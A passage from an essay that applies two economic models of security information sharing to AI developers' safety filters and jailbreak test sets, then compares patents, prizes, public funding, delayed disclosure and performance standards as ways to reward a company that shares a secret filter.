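Two well-known economic models of how sharing information affects spending on computer security seem to conflict. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn find that companies spend less on security when they share what they learn. In *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005), Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose find that sharing and security investment rise together.

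A simplified example illustrates the 2003 result. Suppose Company A loses $48 million a year to fraudsters who misuse its chatbot, and each $10 million research project halves the remaining loss. The first project would save $24 million, the second $12 million and the third only $6 million. Company A therefore runs two projects, which leaves it with $12 million in fraud losses. Company B is in the same position and does the same.

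If the two companies share everything, each can run one project and use the other's results. Each still ends up with a loss of $12 million, but spends $10 million instead of $20 million. Half of the old spending was duplication, so lower spending isn't a bad sign here. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn show that security can even improve while each company spends less.

Even with sharing, neither company would pay $10 million for a third project that saves it $6 million, although the project would save the two companies $12 million together. Each company would also like to use the other's results without sending its own. If both cut back to one project and then neither sent anything, each would lose $24 million a year, twice as much as before they agreed to share. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn conclude that sharing needs some extra incentive to prevent this. For example, the companies could agree in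 advance who runs which project and exchange the results at the same time.

Gal-Or and Ghose add customers. In their model, two competitors decide how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set their prices. Better security attracts customers, and some of the benefit reaches the competitor as well. When one company shares more, the other has a reason to share and invest more too. They also find that sharing is worth more when the two products are close substitutes, partly because better security makes competition on price less fierce. (Customers may pay for some of that gain.)

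Suppose Company A has 100 hospital customers, and a $10 million project to reduce wrongful refusals would earn it $60,000 from each. That comes to $6 million, so the project isn't worth doing. If all chatbots became safer and hospitals that had avoided them started buying, Company A might have 200 hospital customers. The same project would then earn $12 million and be worth doing.

The results differ because a rival's knowledge can raise or lower the value of a company's next dollar of research. Let V(x, r) be the value a company gets from spending x on safety when its rivals share an amount r of knowledge. Sharing reduces investment if a higher r lowers ∂V/∂x, the gain from spending a little more, and increases investment if a higher r raises it. In the fraud example, Company B's project has already removed half the losses Company A's next project could have prevented. In the hospital example,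 the shared knowledge brings in customers who make the next project more profitable.

Once Company B receives a finished filter against biological weapons that misses only 3 in 100 skilled attacks, it has much less reason to develop its own. The effect on customers is probably weak unless independent auditors publish miss rates.

A shared collection of jailbreaks is more likely to increase research. Engineers who have 10,000 attacks to test against can find more weaknesses in a day than engineers who must invent their own, so each day of their work is worth more. This supports sharing tests and attacks freely among trusted developers, and taking more care over how companies share finished filters.

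Both models concern companies that mainly protect themselves and their customers, whereas an epidemic would mostly hurt other people.

### Paying the inventor

In a footnote to his 1973 ruling, Real gave some credence to the theory that industry works successfully on such problems only when the government adds a profit motive. The government can add one in several ways while still spreading the invention, but some of them work better for a seat belt than for a filter that is kept secret.

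| Reward | How the inventor earns money | Does it suit a secret method? |
|---|---|---|
| Patent with licences | Rivals pay royalties | Poorly, because a patent publishes the method |
| Prize | A government or industry fund pays for a result | Yes, if the winner hands over the method in confidence |
| Public funding | The government pays for the research in advance | For new methods, but not those companies already have |
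| Delayed disclosure | The company profits from its lead, then shares | Yes |
| Performance standard | The company sells or licenses its method to rivals that need it | Yes |

A patent worked for the seat belt because publishing the design endangered nobody, and anyone could look inside a rival's car to see whether it had been copied. To patent its filter, Company A would have to explain it to attackers as well as rivals, and it could hardly tell whether Company B was running a copy on its own servers. Software has also been harder to patent in the United States since a 2014 Supreme Court decision.

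Company A could instead license the filter as a trade secret, under a contract that requires rivals to keep it confidential. The main difficulty, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962, is that buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. An independent test largely solves this problem. If an auditor has found that the filter misses 3 attacks in 100, Company B can buy it without first seeing how it works.

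A prize is useful when officials don't know what a method costs to develop. In the running example, sharing the filter leaves Company A $15 million worse off, so any larger prize would persuade it to share. Officials could announce a sum and see who entered, whereas if they bought the secret afterwards, they would have to take the company's word for this figure. But a prize needs a target that officials can measure, and companies might build filters that do well on the attacks in the official test and badly on new ones. The fund might also pay for research that a company would have done anyway.

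Public funding is cheaper when it works, because the government pays $10 million for the research and doesn't have to compensate anyone for lost customers. It can also support work that no company would find profitable. However, university researchers may lack access to the most capable models, and the filters they develop may not work well on those models.

Delayed disclosure doesn't require anyone to set a price. In the earlier embargo example, Company A spent $10 million on research and earned $16 million from its six-month lead. A much longer delay would earn the company more, but attackers might have learned to beat the filter by the time anyone else received it. Delay is therefore a poor way to share urgent repairs, such as one for the split-request gap.

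A performance standard could work best with confidential licences. Suppose regulators required every frontier developer's filter to miss no more than 3 in 100 attacks in an independent test. Company B could spend $10 million developing its own filter or pay Company A $5 million to license its method. If Company A had four rivals in this position and all of them bought licences, it would receive $20million, which would make up for what it lost by sharing, and each rival would save $5 million. A rival with a better idea could still develop and sell it.

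Company A might prefer not to license its method, because rivals that couldn't meet the standard would have to withdraw their products. Regulators could prevent this by giving developers enough time to build their own filters, or by requiring Company A to license its method at a reasonable price. Officials would again have to set a price for a compulsory licence, but Company B's cost of developing a filter would give them a rough upper limit. Regulators would also have to keep raising the standard, as IIHS did with its braking test, because a company whose filter already passes has less reason to pay for a better one.
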